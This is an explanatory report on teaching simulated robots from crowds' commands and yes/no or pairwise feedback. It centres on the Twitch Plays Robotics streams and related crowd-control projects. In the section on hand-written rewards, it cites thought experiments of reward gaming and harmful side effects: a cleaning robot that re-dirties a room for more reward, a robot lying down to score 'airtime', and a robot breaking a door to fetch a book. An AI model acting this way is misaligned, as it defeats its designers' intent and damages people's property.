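# Training Embodied Agents on a Crowd's Commands and Positive or Negative Feedback

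## Background: teaching a robot by command and verdict

In crowd-based training of embodied agents, many people, most of them online and without training in robotics, give a robot commands in ordinary language and then say whether it obeyed. An embodied agent is a program that senses and acts through a physical or simulated body. A learning algorithm uses the people's answers to change what the agent does when it receives the same command again. Nobody in the crowd has to write code or show the robot the right movement.

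### One cycle

Suppose a website streams live video of a simulated robot with four legs. A viewer types "jump" into the chat. The software converts the word to a number and feeds it to the robot's controller, a small neural network that also takes in readings from touch sensors and joints. For thirty seconds the robot crouches, kicks out two legs, tips over and gets up again. Of the ten people watching, seven type "y" for yes and three type "n" for no. The software then alters the controller, and the next run begins. This run is invented, but the set-up follows one that Mahoor, Felag and Bongard (2017) ran day and night for a month on the streaming site Twitch, described in *Morphology dictates a robot's ability to ground crowd-proposed language*.

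The robot's controller implements its policy, the rule for choosing an action based on the command and what the robot senses. Instruction following means choosing actions that carry out the command. A robot that makes the same leap after "jump" and "stop" is not following instructions, even if it leaps well.

To this robot, "jump" starts out as an arbitrary number. Grounding links the word to sensations and actions, so that the number reliably leads the robot to push off with its legs and get the sensor readings that go with leaving the floor. Mahoor and colleagues argue that this link is not enough. A robot that smashes through a door to bring someone a book has connected "fetch" with actions in the world, but it has also done something its owner would hate. They therefore wanted robots to also ground commands in the crowd's approval, which they used as a rough stand-in for human values.

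Seven yeses and three noes have to become a single number before most algorithms can use them. Where Mahoor and colleagues needed one figure per run, they computed (yes − no) / (yes + no), which here gives 0.4. A number that training tries to make as large as possible is a reward, and reinforcement learning is the family of methods that adjust a policy by trial and error to increase it. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, give the standard form of what the agent maximises from time step *t* onwards:

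G(t) = R(t+1) + γR(t+2) + γ²R(t+3) + …

R is the reward at each step, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The formula shows why a crowd's verdict is hard to learn from. Mahoor and colleagues' simulator took 1,800 steps in thirty seconds, so a single verdict at the end means 1,799 zeros followed by 0.4. With γ at 0.99, that verdict would count for roughly a seventy-millionth of its value at the first step. The problem of deciding which earlier movements the viewers were reacting to is called credit assignment.

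Mahoor and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm, which doesn't have to work out which of a robot's movements earned positive feedback. When one robot pleased the crowd more than another, the algorithm replaced the less popular robot with a randomly altered copy of the more popular one. However, this method learns very little from each run.

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), it is usually impractical for people to supply the reward at every step, because this takes too much effort, the learner must wait for each answer, and people struggle to give consistent numbers. Many systems instead train a reward model to predict how people would judge a behaviour, and use its predictions in place of live feedback.

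### What different kinds of feedback ask and tell

The viewers' "y" and "n" are evaluative feedback, a positive or negative signal about what the agent did that doesn't indicate what it should have done. Other teaching methods exist, and a crowd can use some of them better than others.

| Feedback | What the person does | What the learner gets |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluative feedback | Watches one attempt at a jump and answers yes or no, or gives a score | A value for that attempt |
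| Pairwise comparison | Watches two attempts and picks the better | An ordering of the two, both of which may be bad |
| Correction | Watches an attempt, imagines a better one and supplies the change | A step from what the agent did towards something better |
| Demonstration | Performs the jump, or steers the robot through it | A complete example to imitate |

Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, separate these types partly by whether the person evaluates or instructs, and whether they react to actual behaviour or have to imagine it. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, write them as functions. If ξ is a stretch of behaviour, a rating maps ξ to a number, and a comparison maps a pair (ξ₁, ξ₂) to "better", "worse" or "equal". A correction is a change Δξ such that ξ + Δξ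 is better than ξ. A demonstration takes no observed behaviour as input. Because the person produces it from scratch, it can give the learner a lot of information, but it may bear no relation to anything the robot can currently do.

A yes-or-no verdict and a choice between two clips each carry at most one bit of information. To judge a single jump, a person needs their own standard of what counts as jumping, which may drift, whereas a person comparing two jumps can judge one against the other. The *Survey* accordingly rates comparisons as easier to give than scores and less prone to inconsistency. But comparisons require two attempts that people can sensibly compare, and a robot jumping on open floor is hard to compare with one dodging a ball.

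Metz, Geiszl and colleagues tested six types of feedback in ten simulated environments, computing the feedback from a known reward instead of asking people. With error-free feedback, the types gave broadly comparable results, and none was best in every environment. Demonstrations worked best for a swimming robot, for example, while descriptions of good and bad features did best more generally. But people, unlike a simulated judge, can get bored or misunderstand the question, and the ratings in that test ran from 1 to 10, which gives much more information than yes or no. With real people, the choice of feedback type depends on what they are able and willing to provide.

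Judging a robot's movements takes less physical effort than demonstrating them, but it is unclear whether it also takes less mental effort. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), twelve people chose between pairs of simulated robot-arm movements, and twelve others corrected a robot by guiding its arm by hand. On a standard workload questionnaire, physical demand averaged 3.8 for choosing and 31.7 for guiding. Overall workload averaged 17.4 for choosing and 24.2 for guiding, a difference that chance could explain in groups this small. With physical demand left out, the averages were 20.1 and 22.7. For a crowd on the internet, access matters more than effort, because viewers cannot reach the robot's arm but anyone who can see the video can answer yes or no.

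### Why anyone wants this data

The usual alternative is for an engineer to write the reward by hand, which is hard even for a command as simple as "jump". If the engineer rewards the height of the robot's head, a tall robot scores well by standing still. If the engineer rewards time with no foot on the floor, a robot can collect the reward lying on its back. Poole and Lee say that, in general, part of an intention may be lost when someone translates it into rules. Their examples are a cleaning robot that knocks over the furniture as it cleans, and another that dirties the room again to earn more reward for cleaning it.

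Fixing the rule may just create a different problem. In Mahoor and colleagues' version of the problem, engineers penalise the book-fetching robot for breaking doors. Someone then sends it for life-saving medicine behind another jammed door, and it comes back without the medicine. People watching would easily tell the two cases apart.

All of these are thought experiments. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) reports a small observed case, in which five volunteers compared clips of simulated robots. Each clip's score under the written objective appeared above it. In some comparisons, most of the volunteers still preferred the lower-scoring clip because the higher-scoring movement looked clumsy or indirect. The example shows that people's preferences can differ from the written objective, but five volunteers are too few to show how common this is.

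Some commands are very hard to turn into a written objective. In *Crowd grounding*, Matthews and Bongard started their own public stream with two commands, "moving" and "being interesting", and chose the second because it is unclear how anyone would specify it formally. They also point out that some robots' bodies make demonstration hard, even for actions that viewers can judge. A person can show a humanoid robot how to walk, but would find it hard to show a round robot how to roll, or to show "grasping" to a robot that picks things up with an electromagnet.

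The difficulty of writing a reward for "being interesting" is probably a weaker argument for crowds than it first appears. The most popular commands on Matthews and Bongard's stream were walking, jumping, running, clapping and rolling, and an engineer could write at least a crude reward for each. The clumsy clips support a stronger argument, that people watching the result can want something slightly different even where a written objective exists. Their verdict brings that difference into training, although a "yes" is only partial evidence of what they meant.

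### Who the crowd is

"Crowd" can refer to several kinds of people. Unpaid viewers watch the stream because it amuses them and leave when they get bored. They can propose commands as well as judge. Matthews and Bongard found theirs through Twitch and Reddit. Paid online workers judge the clips an employer sends them, usually under written instructions. Users of a product have their own task to finish and may press thumbs up or thumbs down while doing it.

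Paid workers, product users and stream viewers differ in who chooses the behaviour they judge. The researcher chooses the clips for paid workers, and so knows how they were sampled. Product users choose for themselves what to judge, and Metz and colleagues, in their 2024 taxonomy, warn that an optional thumbs-up probably signals a stronger reaction than the same answer to a direct question. A user's silence is even harder to interpret, because it may mean agreement or that the user had stopped looking. Stream viewers fall between these two cases, since the software chooses what to show and asks everyone for a verdict, but nobody has to answer.

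*A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed twenty studies from 2020 to 2025 that trained robots with real participants. Most were pilot experiments with fewer than 25 people. Results from supervised laboratory sessions may not carry over to strangers giving commands and feedback in a chat window.

### Where information drops out

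Information about what a crowd wants can be lost at five stages of training the controller: choosing the command, watching the robot, judging what it does, assigning the feedback to a behaviour, and combining input from different people.

A robot can attempt only one command at a time. On Mahoor and colleagues' stream, the command that viewers typed most often in a three-minute window was used for the next window, so a request with slightly fewer votes had no effect on what the robots did. Matthews and Bongard drew commands at random in proportion to how often people had proposed them, which gave rare requests a chance, but their software rejected any command containing a word that its language model did not recognise.

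Feedback also requires someone to be watching. Matthews and Bongard's stream showed over two million runs in more than nine months, and only about 1.2% drew any response. Safety measures can also limit what people see. Merker and colleagues showed participants simulated movements because a real arm making arbitrary movements could hurt somebody, and a safety filter would have hidden the bad behaviour. They note that a reward model trained only on acceptable behaviour tends to overrate behaviour that people would reject.

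A verdict reduces a robot's whole performance to one keystroke, and the way a system asks for it can affect the answer. Coroiu and colleagues put 44 people in a virtual-reality workshop where they sorted crates alongside a robot and gave thumbs up or down on whether it kept enough distance. Those who answered when a prompt appeared gave 93% positive verdicts. Those who opened the question whenever they chose gave 78%, and although they answered less often, their verdicts matched much more closely how safe they later said they had felt. The researchers see two possible flaws in the prompted version. The prompt came just as the robot finished a delivery, which may have put people in a generous mood, and because the robots always stopped short of a collision, the distance was in a sense always "enough". The experiment therefore does not show that prompting in general produces insincere praise,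 but it does show that people can give mostly positive verdicts while feeling uneasy.

Even a clear verdict can be credited to the wrong behaviour, because video reaches viewers late. On Mahoor and colleagues' stream, a "yes" meant for one robot could arrive after the software had switched to the next. They gave successive robots different colours and asked viewers to type the colour's first letter with each vote. Matthews and Bongard also used colours, credited each vote to the latest run in which that robot had appeared, and kept a robot off the screen until three other runs had passed. These methods match each vote to the right robot, but not to the moment of its thirty-second run that the viewer had in mind.

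Finally, the system has to combine many people's signals into one. The tally of 0.4 for the imaginary jump does not show that three viewers said no. A run that only one person watched and liked gets the maximum score of 1, well above the run that seven out of ten approved. People in a crowd also contribute unequally. On Matthews and Bongard's stream, one person sent 3,963 signals, while the median participant sent six. Based on the average of 38 per person, that one viewer supplied between a tenth and an eighth of all the signals the robots learned from.

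## Robots taught by viewers of a public video stream

Josh Bongard's laboratory at the University of Vermont has shown simulated robots to the public three times under the name Twitch Plays Robotics. The name comes from "Twitch Plays" streams, where viewers jointly play a video game by typing moves into the chat. The group had earlier trained models to predict how a trainer would judge a robot, but those trainers were computer programs standing in for people. The group used the streams to find out whether unpaid strangers would give commands and feedback that a machine could learn from.

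Anetsberger and Bongard describe the first stream, from 2015, in *Robots can ground crowd-proposed symbols by forming theories of group mind*. Mahoor and colleagues ran the second in 2017, and Matthews and Bongard ran the third from May 2019 to March 2020.

| | 2015 | 2017 | 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 22 days | 31 days | over nine months |
| People taking part | 424 | 550 | 1,058 |
| Feedback | 7,503 yes/no signals | 12,247 yes/no signals and 4,982 likes or dislikes | at least one choice on 28,409 runs |
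| Different commands | 266 issued | 516 issued | 641 proposed |
| Robots | two bodies, random movements | ten body types, evolving | bodies and controllers both evolving |
| What the controller received | nothing about the command | one random number per command | word embeddings |
| Choice of command | most votes in three minutes | most votes in three minutes | random draw, weighted by past proposals |

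### 2015: verdicts on random movements

The robots of 2015 could only obey by accident, because no command ever reached them. One had three body segments and two hinge joints. The other had seven segments, four of them legs, and six joints. The software switched between the two every hour, and every thirty seconds it drew a new controller at random. The controller told each joint what angle to take at time *t*:

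angle = α sin(βt + γ)

Here α sets how far the joint swings, β how fast, and γ where in the swing it starts. When the crowd asked for a jump, the software showed six of these random movements in a row, and viewers judged whether the robot was obeying in each one. They mostly said no, and only 28% of the signals over the whole stream were positive.

Viewers saw the video ten to twenty seconds late, so they included the robot's colour in each verdict. They typed "by" if the blue robot was obeying and "vn" if the violet one wasn't. The software counted only verdicts on the current robot or the one before it. Almost any short chat message that got past Twitch's word filter counted as a vote for the next command, even a remark like "that was funny". In later versions, viewers were asked to put a symbol in front of a command.

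"Jump" became the command 385 times, compared with 58 for "walk forward" and 41 for "move forward". Anetsberger and Bongard noticed that the most popular commands suited the robots' bodies. Most viewers asked for movements that a jointed body on a floor might manage, rather than "clap your hands" or "prove Fermat's Last Theorem". The researchers compare this to the way carers simplify their speech for a small child. The third stream makes the comparison less convincing, since "clapping" was one of its five most popular commands, although its robots had mirror-symmetric bodies and some may have been able to clap after a fashion.

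Viewers judged only 6,388 of the 57,108 runs. Those runs received about 1.2 verdicts each on average, so at least four in five of them had only one. The feedback on most judged runs was therefore one person's opinion rather than that of the "group mind" in the paper's title.

### Predicting the verdict on "jump"

After the stream closed, Anetsberger and Bongard tested whether the verdicts on "jump" followed any pattern that a program could learn. Each controller fully determined its robot's movements, so they could replay the runs in the simulator with a touch sensor added to every body segment. Each sensor read 1 when its segment touched the ground and 0 otherwise. This produced data for 1,037 runs of the simpler robot and 675 of the more complex one.

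They then trained very small neural networks for each robot. Each network had one input per body segment and one output, which fed back into itself so that earlier contacts could affect later values. This gave four adjustable weights for the simple robot and eight for the complex one. Each network processed more than 3,000 time steps of touch data, and its final output predicted (yes − no) / (yes + no).

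About 78% of the "jump" runs had received nothing but noes. A network that always predicted −1 would have looked quite accurate, so the researchers split the runs into two groups and gave the groups equal weight:

e = ½ × (mean of |o − o′| / 2 over unanimously rejected runs + mean of |o − o′| / 2 over all other runs)

Here o is the actual verdict and o′ is the predicted one. Dividing by 2 keeps each error between 0 and 1, since the largest possible gap, from −1 to 1, is 2. In a plain average, the network that always predicts −1 would have an error of at most about 0.22. Under this formula its error can reach 0.5, because it gets the first group entirely right and the second almost entirely wrong. If every run had a unanimous verdict, any constant prediction would have an error of exactly 0.5.

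For each robot, the researchers randomly split the data in half 100 times, training a network on one half and testing it on the other. They also ran two controls. In the first, they shuffled the verdicts among the test runs, because a network that had learned only how common yeses and noes were would do equally well on shuffled verdicts. In the second, they gave the network random weights to see whether a network of this shape would do well without training. For both robots, the trained networks had lower errors than either control (p < 0.001). That p-value somewhat overstates the certainty, because the 100 networks learned from overlapping data.

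Viewers also tended to give better verdicts to runs in which the robot spent less time touching the ground. Anetsberger and Bongard couldn't tell whether the networks had learned this simple relationship or something subtler. The networks received only ground-contact data, so they couldn't distinguish a clean leap from a clumsy bounce with the same contact pattern. Viewers' verdicts on "jump" were consistent enough to be partly predictable, but no robot got better at jumping.

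### 2017: letting the verdicts change the robots

Mahoor and colleagues connected the feedback to the robots themselves. Their ten body types were four branching shapes made of 2 to 30 cylinders, four robots with legs, a snake, and a sphere with a pendulum inside. Viewers still chose the command in the three-minute vote, and "move" was the default if nobody voted.

The software assigned each new command a random number between −1 and 1 and fed that number to a single input neuron of the controller. This let a robot react differently to different commands, but the numbers were unrelated to the words' meanings. Suppose "jump" is 0.31, "stop" is 0.33 and "hop" is −0.80. A robot that has evolved to jump when it receives 0.31 will probably jump at "stop" too, and what it has learned about "jump" won't help it with "hop".

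Viewers could still answer yes or no, and could also type "l" or "d" after a robot's colour to say that they liked or disliked it. Twitch Plays Robotics' *FAQs* explain likes and dislikes with the example of a robot that jumps when the command is "do not jump". The robot deserves a "no", but a viewer who thinks it could become a good jumper can protect it with a "like".

The software kept fifty robots, initially five of each type. While viewers watched one, it picked two others at random and compared three totals for each:

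- obedience, meaning yeses minus noes
- popularity, meaning likes minus dislikes
- the number of runs the robot had had.

A robot won if it was ahead on both obedience and popularity without having had more runs. An altered copy of the winner then replaced the loser. The condition on runs stopped a robot from winning simply because it had been on screen longer.

This process didn't produce enough interesting new behaviour to hold an audience, so the team bred 200 more robots off screen. The software ran each robot twice, once with the command number at 1 and once at −1, and favoured those that took very different paths in the two runs. Once an hour, one of these robots joined the main fifty, coloured silver so viewers would recognise it as new. It had evolved to respond differently to the two commands, but no human had yet checked whether either response was correct.

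### Why the robots didn't learn more commands

After a month, Mahoor and colleagues found no sign that the robots were obeying a growing number of commands. They mainly blame catastrophic forgetting, which normally means that a network loses an old skill as it learns a new one. On the stream, skills were lost when the robots that had them were replaced. For example, a robot that jumps whatever the command can do well while the crowd keeps asking for "jump". When the crowd asks for "stop", the robot gets negative feedback and is replaced by a copy of a less active one, so it may be gone when "jump" wins the vote again. The replacement rule made this likely because it compared robots' total feedback, regardless of which commands had earned it.

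The team also suspected the single input neuron, but they tested neither explanation. Their figures suggest a third, that each robot received too little feedback. More than 2,000 robots passed through the main population, and the crowd gave 12,247 yes/no signals, or about six per robot. Six signals can hardly show whether a robot reliably obeys one command, and viewers issued 516 commands.

The screen did show a running measure of progress. For each command, the software took the time between its first and last appearance in the chat, cut it into two halves, and computed a score:

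C = (Y₂ − N₂) − (Y₁ − N₁)

Y and N are the yeses and noes in each half. If "jump" gets 10 yeses and 20 noes in the first half, then 25 yeses and 15 noes in the second, its score is 10 − (−10) = 20. The project's *FAQs* give "be a robot" as an example of a low-scoring command. Every robot obeys it from the start, so with 50 yeses in each half it scores 0. One weakness of the measure is that it uses totals, so a growing audience can raise the score by itself. If "be a robot" gets 50 yeses and then 80, it scores 30, although no robot has learned anything.

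Mahoor and colleagues write that viewers also earned one point for every command or piece of feedback, which rewards typing a lot. But according to the FAQs, a viewer's points depended on how often other people answered "yes" while that viewer's commands were active, so viewers had a reason to propose easy commands.

### Critics for "move" and "stop"

The feedback was more useful for prediction. Mahoor and colleagues call a robot safe if it can predict how people will judge an action it is considering. After the stream ended, they trained a network called a critic for each body type to predict the crowd's feedback from the robot's own sensor data.

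"Move" had the most judged runs, probably in part because it was the default. But most of its verdicts were positive, so a critic trained on these alone could do well by always predicting yes. The researchers therefore added the runs under "stop" and flipped their signs. They assumed that a movement viewers had judged negatively under "stop" would have earned a yes under "move", so −1 became +1. Likewise, runs in which viewers had approved of a robot standing still became negative examples.

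The flip makes sense for a robot that runs across the floor or one that stays still. It is less safe for a robot that trembles in place, which might get a "no" under both commands. Flipping the "no" it got for failing to stop would count it as a success at moving. The critic never received the command as an input. Its only inputs were the average movement of the joints and the three coordinates of the head, measured at 100 moments of the run. It only had to learn a scale from still to mobile, which is much easier than understanding two separate words.

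For each body type, the researchers used 100 runs with a score of +1 and 100 with −1. Two types, the stickbot and the twigbot, had too few positive runs, which left eight critics. All but the quadruped's had lower errors on the real verdicts than on shuffled ones. Errors were still fairly high for all eight, and lowest for the robots shaped like a table and a starfish. Mahoor and colleagues suggest that viewers may have found these two easier to judge, but they didn't check.

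Scores of +1 and −1 also mean that everyone who voted on a run agreed, so the critics' data included no contested runs. The chat log contains an example of the disagreement this excluded. Under the command "run", one viewer voted no to the blue robot because it was walking, while another voted yes and explained, "thats how i run". Both voted in good faith but had different ideas of what the word meant.

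Answering questions on Reddit about the 2017 stream, a project researcher with the username zmahoor said that trolling had been her biggest fear but had so far caused no problems. She said this was because Twitch automatically filtered bad language and users took the study seriously when they heard that the US National Science Foundation was funding it. Neither of these would stop a user from giving feedback in bad faith, such as typing "yes" for every robot.

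### From random numbers to word embeddings

For the next version, Mahoor and colleagues planned to replace the random numbers with word2vec, which represents each word as a list of 300 numbers called an embedding. Word2vec learns these lists from large amounts of text, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists. A robot that has learned to obey "stop" might then obey "halt" the first time it receives that command.

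Matthews, Kriegman and colleagues (2019), in *Word2vec to behavior*, tested this idea without a crowd. They compared embeddings by cosine similarity:

similarity = (A · B) / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. This suits a robot for some commands, since "halt" and "stop" score 0.61 while "stop" and "forward" score only 0.13. But "forward" and "backward" score 0.42, more than "stop" and "suspend" at 0.38. Opposites appear in similar sentences, so a robot that acts alike on similar embeddings may confuse the commands it most needs to distinguish.

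The researchers trained simulated robots on "forward", "backward" and three of four words for stopping, and kept the fourth for testing. Instead of human feedback, they used formulas that rewarded the robot for distance forwards, distance backwards, or staying near its starting point, depending on the command. For each of six bodies, they ran the evolutionary algorithm 100 times with the real word embeddings and 100 times with scrambled ones. Scrambling shuffled the order of the numbers in each embedding, which destroyed the similarity between the words for stopping.

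With four of the six bodies, robots trained on real embeddings moved less in response to the unfamiliar word than robots trained on scrambled embeddings. Their understanding was only partial, though, because with five of the six bodies they still moved more in response to the unfamiliar word than to the stopping words they had trained on.

Three of the five training commands meant "stop", so the robots may have learned to stay still when in doubt. To test this, Matthews and colleagues retrained the quadruped with two words for each behaviour, using the misspelling "foward" to have enough words. With scrambled embeddings, the quadruped now moved almost as much at the unfamiliar stopping word as when told to move. With real embeddings, its movement did not differ significantly between the new stopping word and the old ones. This is good evidence that the quadruped was using the similarity between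 the words.

A physical robot with twelve joints did much worse. The researchers loaded it with six controllers from each condition and concluded that the simulated behaviour had not transferred adequately. They point to three controllers that made the robot move differently under different commands. Two of those three came from the scrambled condition, so these partial successes are little evidence in favour of word embeddings.

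### 2019–20: choosing the better of two robots

Matthews and Bongard used the embeddings with a live crowd. Before each run, the software fed an embedding's 300 numbers one after another through a single neuron into five hidden neurons, which had to retain any useful information. Viewers then saw two robots side by side with a question such as "Which is better at walking?" and typed the first letter of the better robot's colour.

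The robot a viewer chose got a positive mark and the other got a negative one. Unlike the yeses and noes in the earlier streams, these marks show only which of the two robots the viewer preferred. A robot can therefore get a positive mark for walking when neither robot walks, or a negative mark when both walk well.

The population was only ten robots. The software deleted a robot when another had more positive and fewer negative marks. Half the time it replaced the deleted robot with an altered copy of the better-rated one, and otherwise with a new random robot. Both bodies and controllers could change. As in 2017, each robot's totals combined its marks from all commands, so a robot that jumped well could still be deleted for rolling badly.

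Robots from longer-surviving lineages got slightly better marks. The rank correlation, which measures how well two orderings agree on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.126 between a robot's generation and its average mark. Almost 60% of first-generation robots received only negative marks before they died, compared with about 40% of those between the third and twenty-third generations. Selection therefore seems to have worked better than random search. Most of the robots with enough feedback to compare did well under a few commands and poorly or indifferently under the rest, which Matthews and Bongard interpret as another sign of forgetting.

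### Two ways to pick the next command

Suppose six of ten viewers ask for "walking", three for "jumping" and one for "dancing". Under the plurality rule of 2015 and 2017, "walking" gets all six runs in the next three minutes. "Jumping" and "dancing" get none, and this continues for as long as the votes stay the same.

Under the proportional rule of 2019–20, each run has a 60% chance of being "walking", 30% of "jumping" and 10% of "dancing". Over six runs, a viewer who wanted dancing has a 53% chance of never seeing it, so the rule is fair only to people who stay for a while. The rule also counts every proposal since the stream began, so a command that was popular in June could keep coming up in December, after everyone who had asked for it had left.

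Proportional sampling sometimes selects commands that only a minority wants, but it spreads the feedback over more commands. Matthews and Bongard's 28,409 judged runs average about 44 for each of the 641 proposed commands, and the unpopular ones received far fewer. Their robots could also face a different command every thirty seconds. When feedback is this scarce, plurality has a practical advantage because it gives viewers several attempts at the same command to judge, but the robots learn only what the largest group wants. Both rules also counted messages, so a viewer who typed a command five times had five times the influence.

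### Did similar commands produce similar behaviour?

Matthews and Bongard used the third stream mainly to test whether robots would act alike when they received commands with similar meanings. They measured the difference in meaning between two words by the distance between their embeddings. "Swim" and "swimming" were close, at 0.13, while "disagreeing" and "launch" were far apart, at 1.17.

To measure the difference in behaviour, they used the crowd's choices. Suppose viewers compare robots A and B at "dance" and prefer A. If they also prefer A to B at "dancing", the two commands count as similar in behaviour. The behavioural distance between two commands is the share of such cases in which the preference switches:

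b = 1 − (matching preferences / all pairs of preferences)

If the same robot wins under both commands in eight cases out of ten, b is 0.2.

Across all pairs of commands, the rank correlation between distance in meaning and distance in behaviour was 0.002. Most pairs had very little data, so the researchers set a minimum amount of feedback and raised it step by step from 1 to 40. The strongest correlation was 0.247, at a minimum of 34.

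Matthews and Bongard tested many thresholds, which raises the chance of finding a pattern in noise. They corrected their p-values for the number of tests and still got p = 0.002 at a threshold of 34. They also found significant positive correlations over a wide range of thresholds above 12, so the result doesn't depend on a single threshold. But the thresholds aren't independent tests, because each stricter filter keeps a subset of the same data. As the filter tightened, the number of command pairs fell from 7,262 to 188, and as few as twenty commands are enough to make 188 pairs. Even the strongest correlation is weak, since squaring it suggests that distance in meaning accounts for about 6% of the variation in the behavioural ranking.

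Filtering also changes which commands are in the test, since popular commands collect more feedback. Matthews and Bongard offer three explanations for the stronger correlation among popular commands and say none has been confirmed. The difference may be an artefact of noise in the less popular commands. Viewers may have preferred robots that acted alike under similar commands, or they may have tended to propose commands that encourage such behaviour.

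A more basic problem is that the behavioural measure can suggest alignment between meaning and behaviour even when robots ignore every command. If one such robot always walks and another always sits still, viewers will pick the walker for "walking" and "running", and the sitter for "standing". By the formula, walking is then close to running and far from standing, but only because of the viewers' choices. A control with scrambled embeddings, like the one in the 2019 study, could have helped to rule this out, but Matthews and Bongard don't report one for the stream. They do describe a video of one robot that moved similarly under "walking" and "moving" and less under "stretching" or "standing", which is encouraging but only one case.

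They also tested the six largest lineages separately, since robots in a lineage had similar bodies, and found significant alignment in just one. This might mean that some bodies make it easier to connect words with actions, as the 2019 study had found under controlled conditions, but one lineage in six is weak evidence. The lineages also mostly existed at different times, with different viewers and commands, and the researchers add that some viewers may have been less honest than others.

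### After March 2020

The Vermont group doesn't appear to have published results from a fourth such stream. The Twitch Plays Robotics web page still invites visitors to start playing, and Foresight's profile of Josh Bongard describes him as running the programme. The US government's catalogue of citizen-science projects lists the project as active but not recruiting volunteers. None of the three mentions a new deployment.

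The closest successor is *Twitch Plays Simulated Soft Robotics* (Kafley, 2022), an undergraduate thesis that Bongard supervised. It let a crowd on Twitch jointly create simulated soft-bodied robots. Kafley left it to future work to let viewers influence how such robots are trained, for example by choosing what to reward.

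## Other ways to collect commands from a crowd

Viewers of the Vermont streams could type any goal, and the robots attempted one chosen by a vote or a weighted draw. In other projects, people have steered a machine directly, spoken to a virtual robot at home, described what a robot had already done, or reworded a command for an action someone else had chosen. The method affects which commands are collected, mainly because it determines who picks the goal.

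### Many people steering one machine

In February 2014 an anonymous developer connected the chat of a Twitch stream to the video game Pokémon Red. Anyone could type one of seven button names, such as "up" or "a", and the software pressed that button in the game. *Collective social behavior in a crowd controlled game* (Aleta and Moreno, 2018) reports that about a million people took part and that the crowd finished the game in 17 days. One person playing alone takes 26 hours on average.

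The game's character could do only one thing at a time, so a command that arrived during an action had no effect. The software also skipped many commands to shorten its queue. Haque (2019) points out in *Twitch Plays Pokemon, Machine Learns Twitch* that buttons were in effect drawn at random, with popular ones more likely to be picked. Matthews and Bongard's robots got their commands by a similar draw, but an unpopular command wasted only thirty seconds, whereas one badly timed "down" in the game could undo everyone else's recent progress.

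This happened at a spot players called the ledge, where the character had to walk beside drops it could fall down but not climb. The crowd took over 15 hours to finish a walk that can be done in under two minutes. The video reached players 20 to 30 seconds late, so they were typing directions for a place the character had already left.

Aleta and Moreno simulated the ledge with 100 players. When all of them sent the best command for where the character had been 25 seconds earlier, the character got stuck in a loop and never escaped. When 1% of the players pressed buttons at random, it did escape, but took almost 3,000 hours on average. The best share of random players was about 40%. Aleta and Moreno conclude that people who went against the majority made the real escape possible. But this depends on the delay, and shortening the delay would improve a crowd-controlled robot more than adding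 random players would.

*A Crude Analysis of Twitch Plays Pokemon* (2014) shows how inputs can collide even with a very short delay. More, in *Twitch Plays TwiPi*, quotes its formula for the expected time to finish:

E = n(1 + NλT) / (Nλ(2q·e^(−λ(N−1)T) − 1))

Here n is the number of correct moves needed, N is the number of players, λ is how many commands each player sends per second, T is the delay in seconds, and q is the chance that a player picks the right command. The exponential term is the chance that no other player's command arrives during the delay. A command that is still right when it arrives counts as a step forward, and any other command counts as a step back.

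With λ = 0.1, T = 0.15 and q = 0.99, one player needs about ten seconds for each step of progress. Eighteen players need about 1.3 seconds, the shortest time for any number of players at these values. With 47 players, steps back outnumber steps forward and the game never ends. The real crowd was far larger and did finish, so the formula is too pessimistic, but it explains why adding players can help at first and then slow progress.

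On the sixth day, after the crowd had been stuck on a puzzle for almost 24 hours, the developer changed the rules. The software now counted commands for ten seconds, later five, and carried out the most popular one. Players protested by typing "start9", which opened and closed the menu repeatedly and stalled the game for eight minutes. The developer removed the vote, then brought it back two hours later as a mode called "democracy". Players could vote to switch between this mode and the original rules, now called "anarchy".

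Switching to democracy required 75% of the votes, and later 80%. Of the nearly 400,000 people who voted on the mode, 54% voted only for democracy and 28% only for anarchy, yet the crowd played most of the game under anarchy. After democracy won a vote, its supporters tended to stop voting and start playing, and the supporters of anarchy switched the mode back. *Crowdsourcing Controller* (2022) describes democracy as slower and more conservative, but notes that it got players past the hardest challenges.

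Crowds have had the same trouble steering physical robots. Rick Giuly let anyone on the internet drive small robots around his house, and PC Gamer's *Man creates real life Twitch Plays by letting the internet drive robots* describes them mostly lurching back and forth as dozens of people steered at once. On the Twitch channel Let's Robot, each typed command moved a robot a few inches. Its founder, Jillian Ogle, told Vice that the channel could switch to voting when it got crowded, but then everyone had to wait for the count.

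More timed how long groups of different sizes took to drive a wheeled robot round similar courses. One driver took 64 seconds, two took 121, four took 57, six took 392, and 29 took 2,281. However, the two largest groups also had a delay of five to eight seconds, so these times don't isolate the effect of adding drivers. With only one time per group, the result for four drivers may be luck.

Direct control produces a lot of data, but the data is poorly suited to teaching a robot to follow instructions. "Left" names a movement but not the reason for it, which lies in the rules of the game or the player's intentions. The same input can also mean opposite things, since players needed "start" for some tasks but used it as a protest at other times. Haque estimated that about 1% of users were trolls, based on unusual patterns in what they typed. But six of the ten measures tracked how often a user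 chose the most or least popular buttons, so someone who honestly disagreed with the crowd could look like a troll.

### Commands from people at home

Amazon's Alexa Prize SimBot Challenge collected commands in full sentences. *Alexa, play with robot* (Shi, Ball and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a contest in which university teams built robot assistants for a simulated environment. In its first public phase, which didn't involve customers, the teams used *TEACh* (Padmakumar, Thomason and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of over 3,000 typed dialogues between pairs of people. In each pair, the Commander knew the household task but couldn't touch anything, while the Follower controlled the robot but didn't know the task. The teams' models had to predict the robot's next actions from the dialogue and its earlier actions.

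In the live phase, anyone with an Echo Show or a Fire TV could say "Alexa, play with robot" and direct a virtual robot through increasingly difficult tasks, then rate it and leave comments, which Amazon passed on to the teams. University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Illinois Team, KingFisher, One of Ten Teams to Advance* (2023) reports that ten teams reached the semifinals after a first period of customer feedback. According to Amazon Science's *Five finalists selected for inaugural Alexa Prize SimBot Challenge*, customer feedback and the quality of the teams' papers helped determine the five finalists, who competed for $650,000 in prizes.

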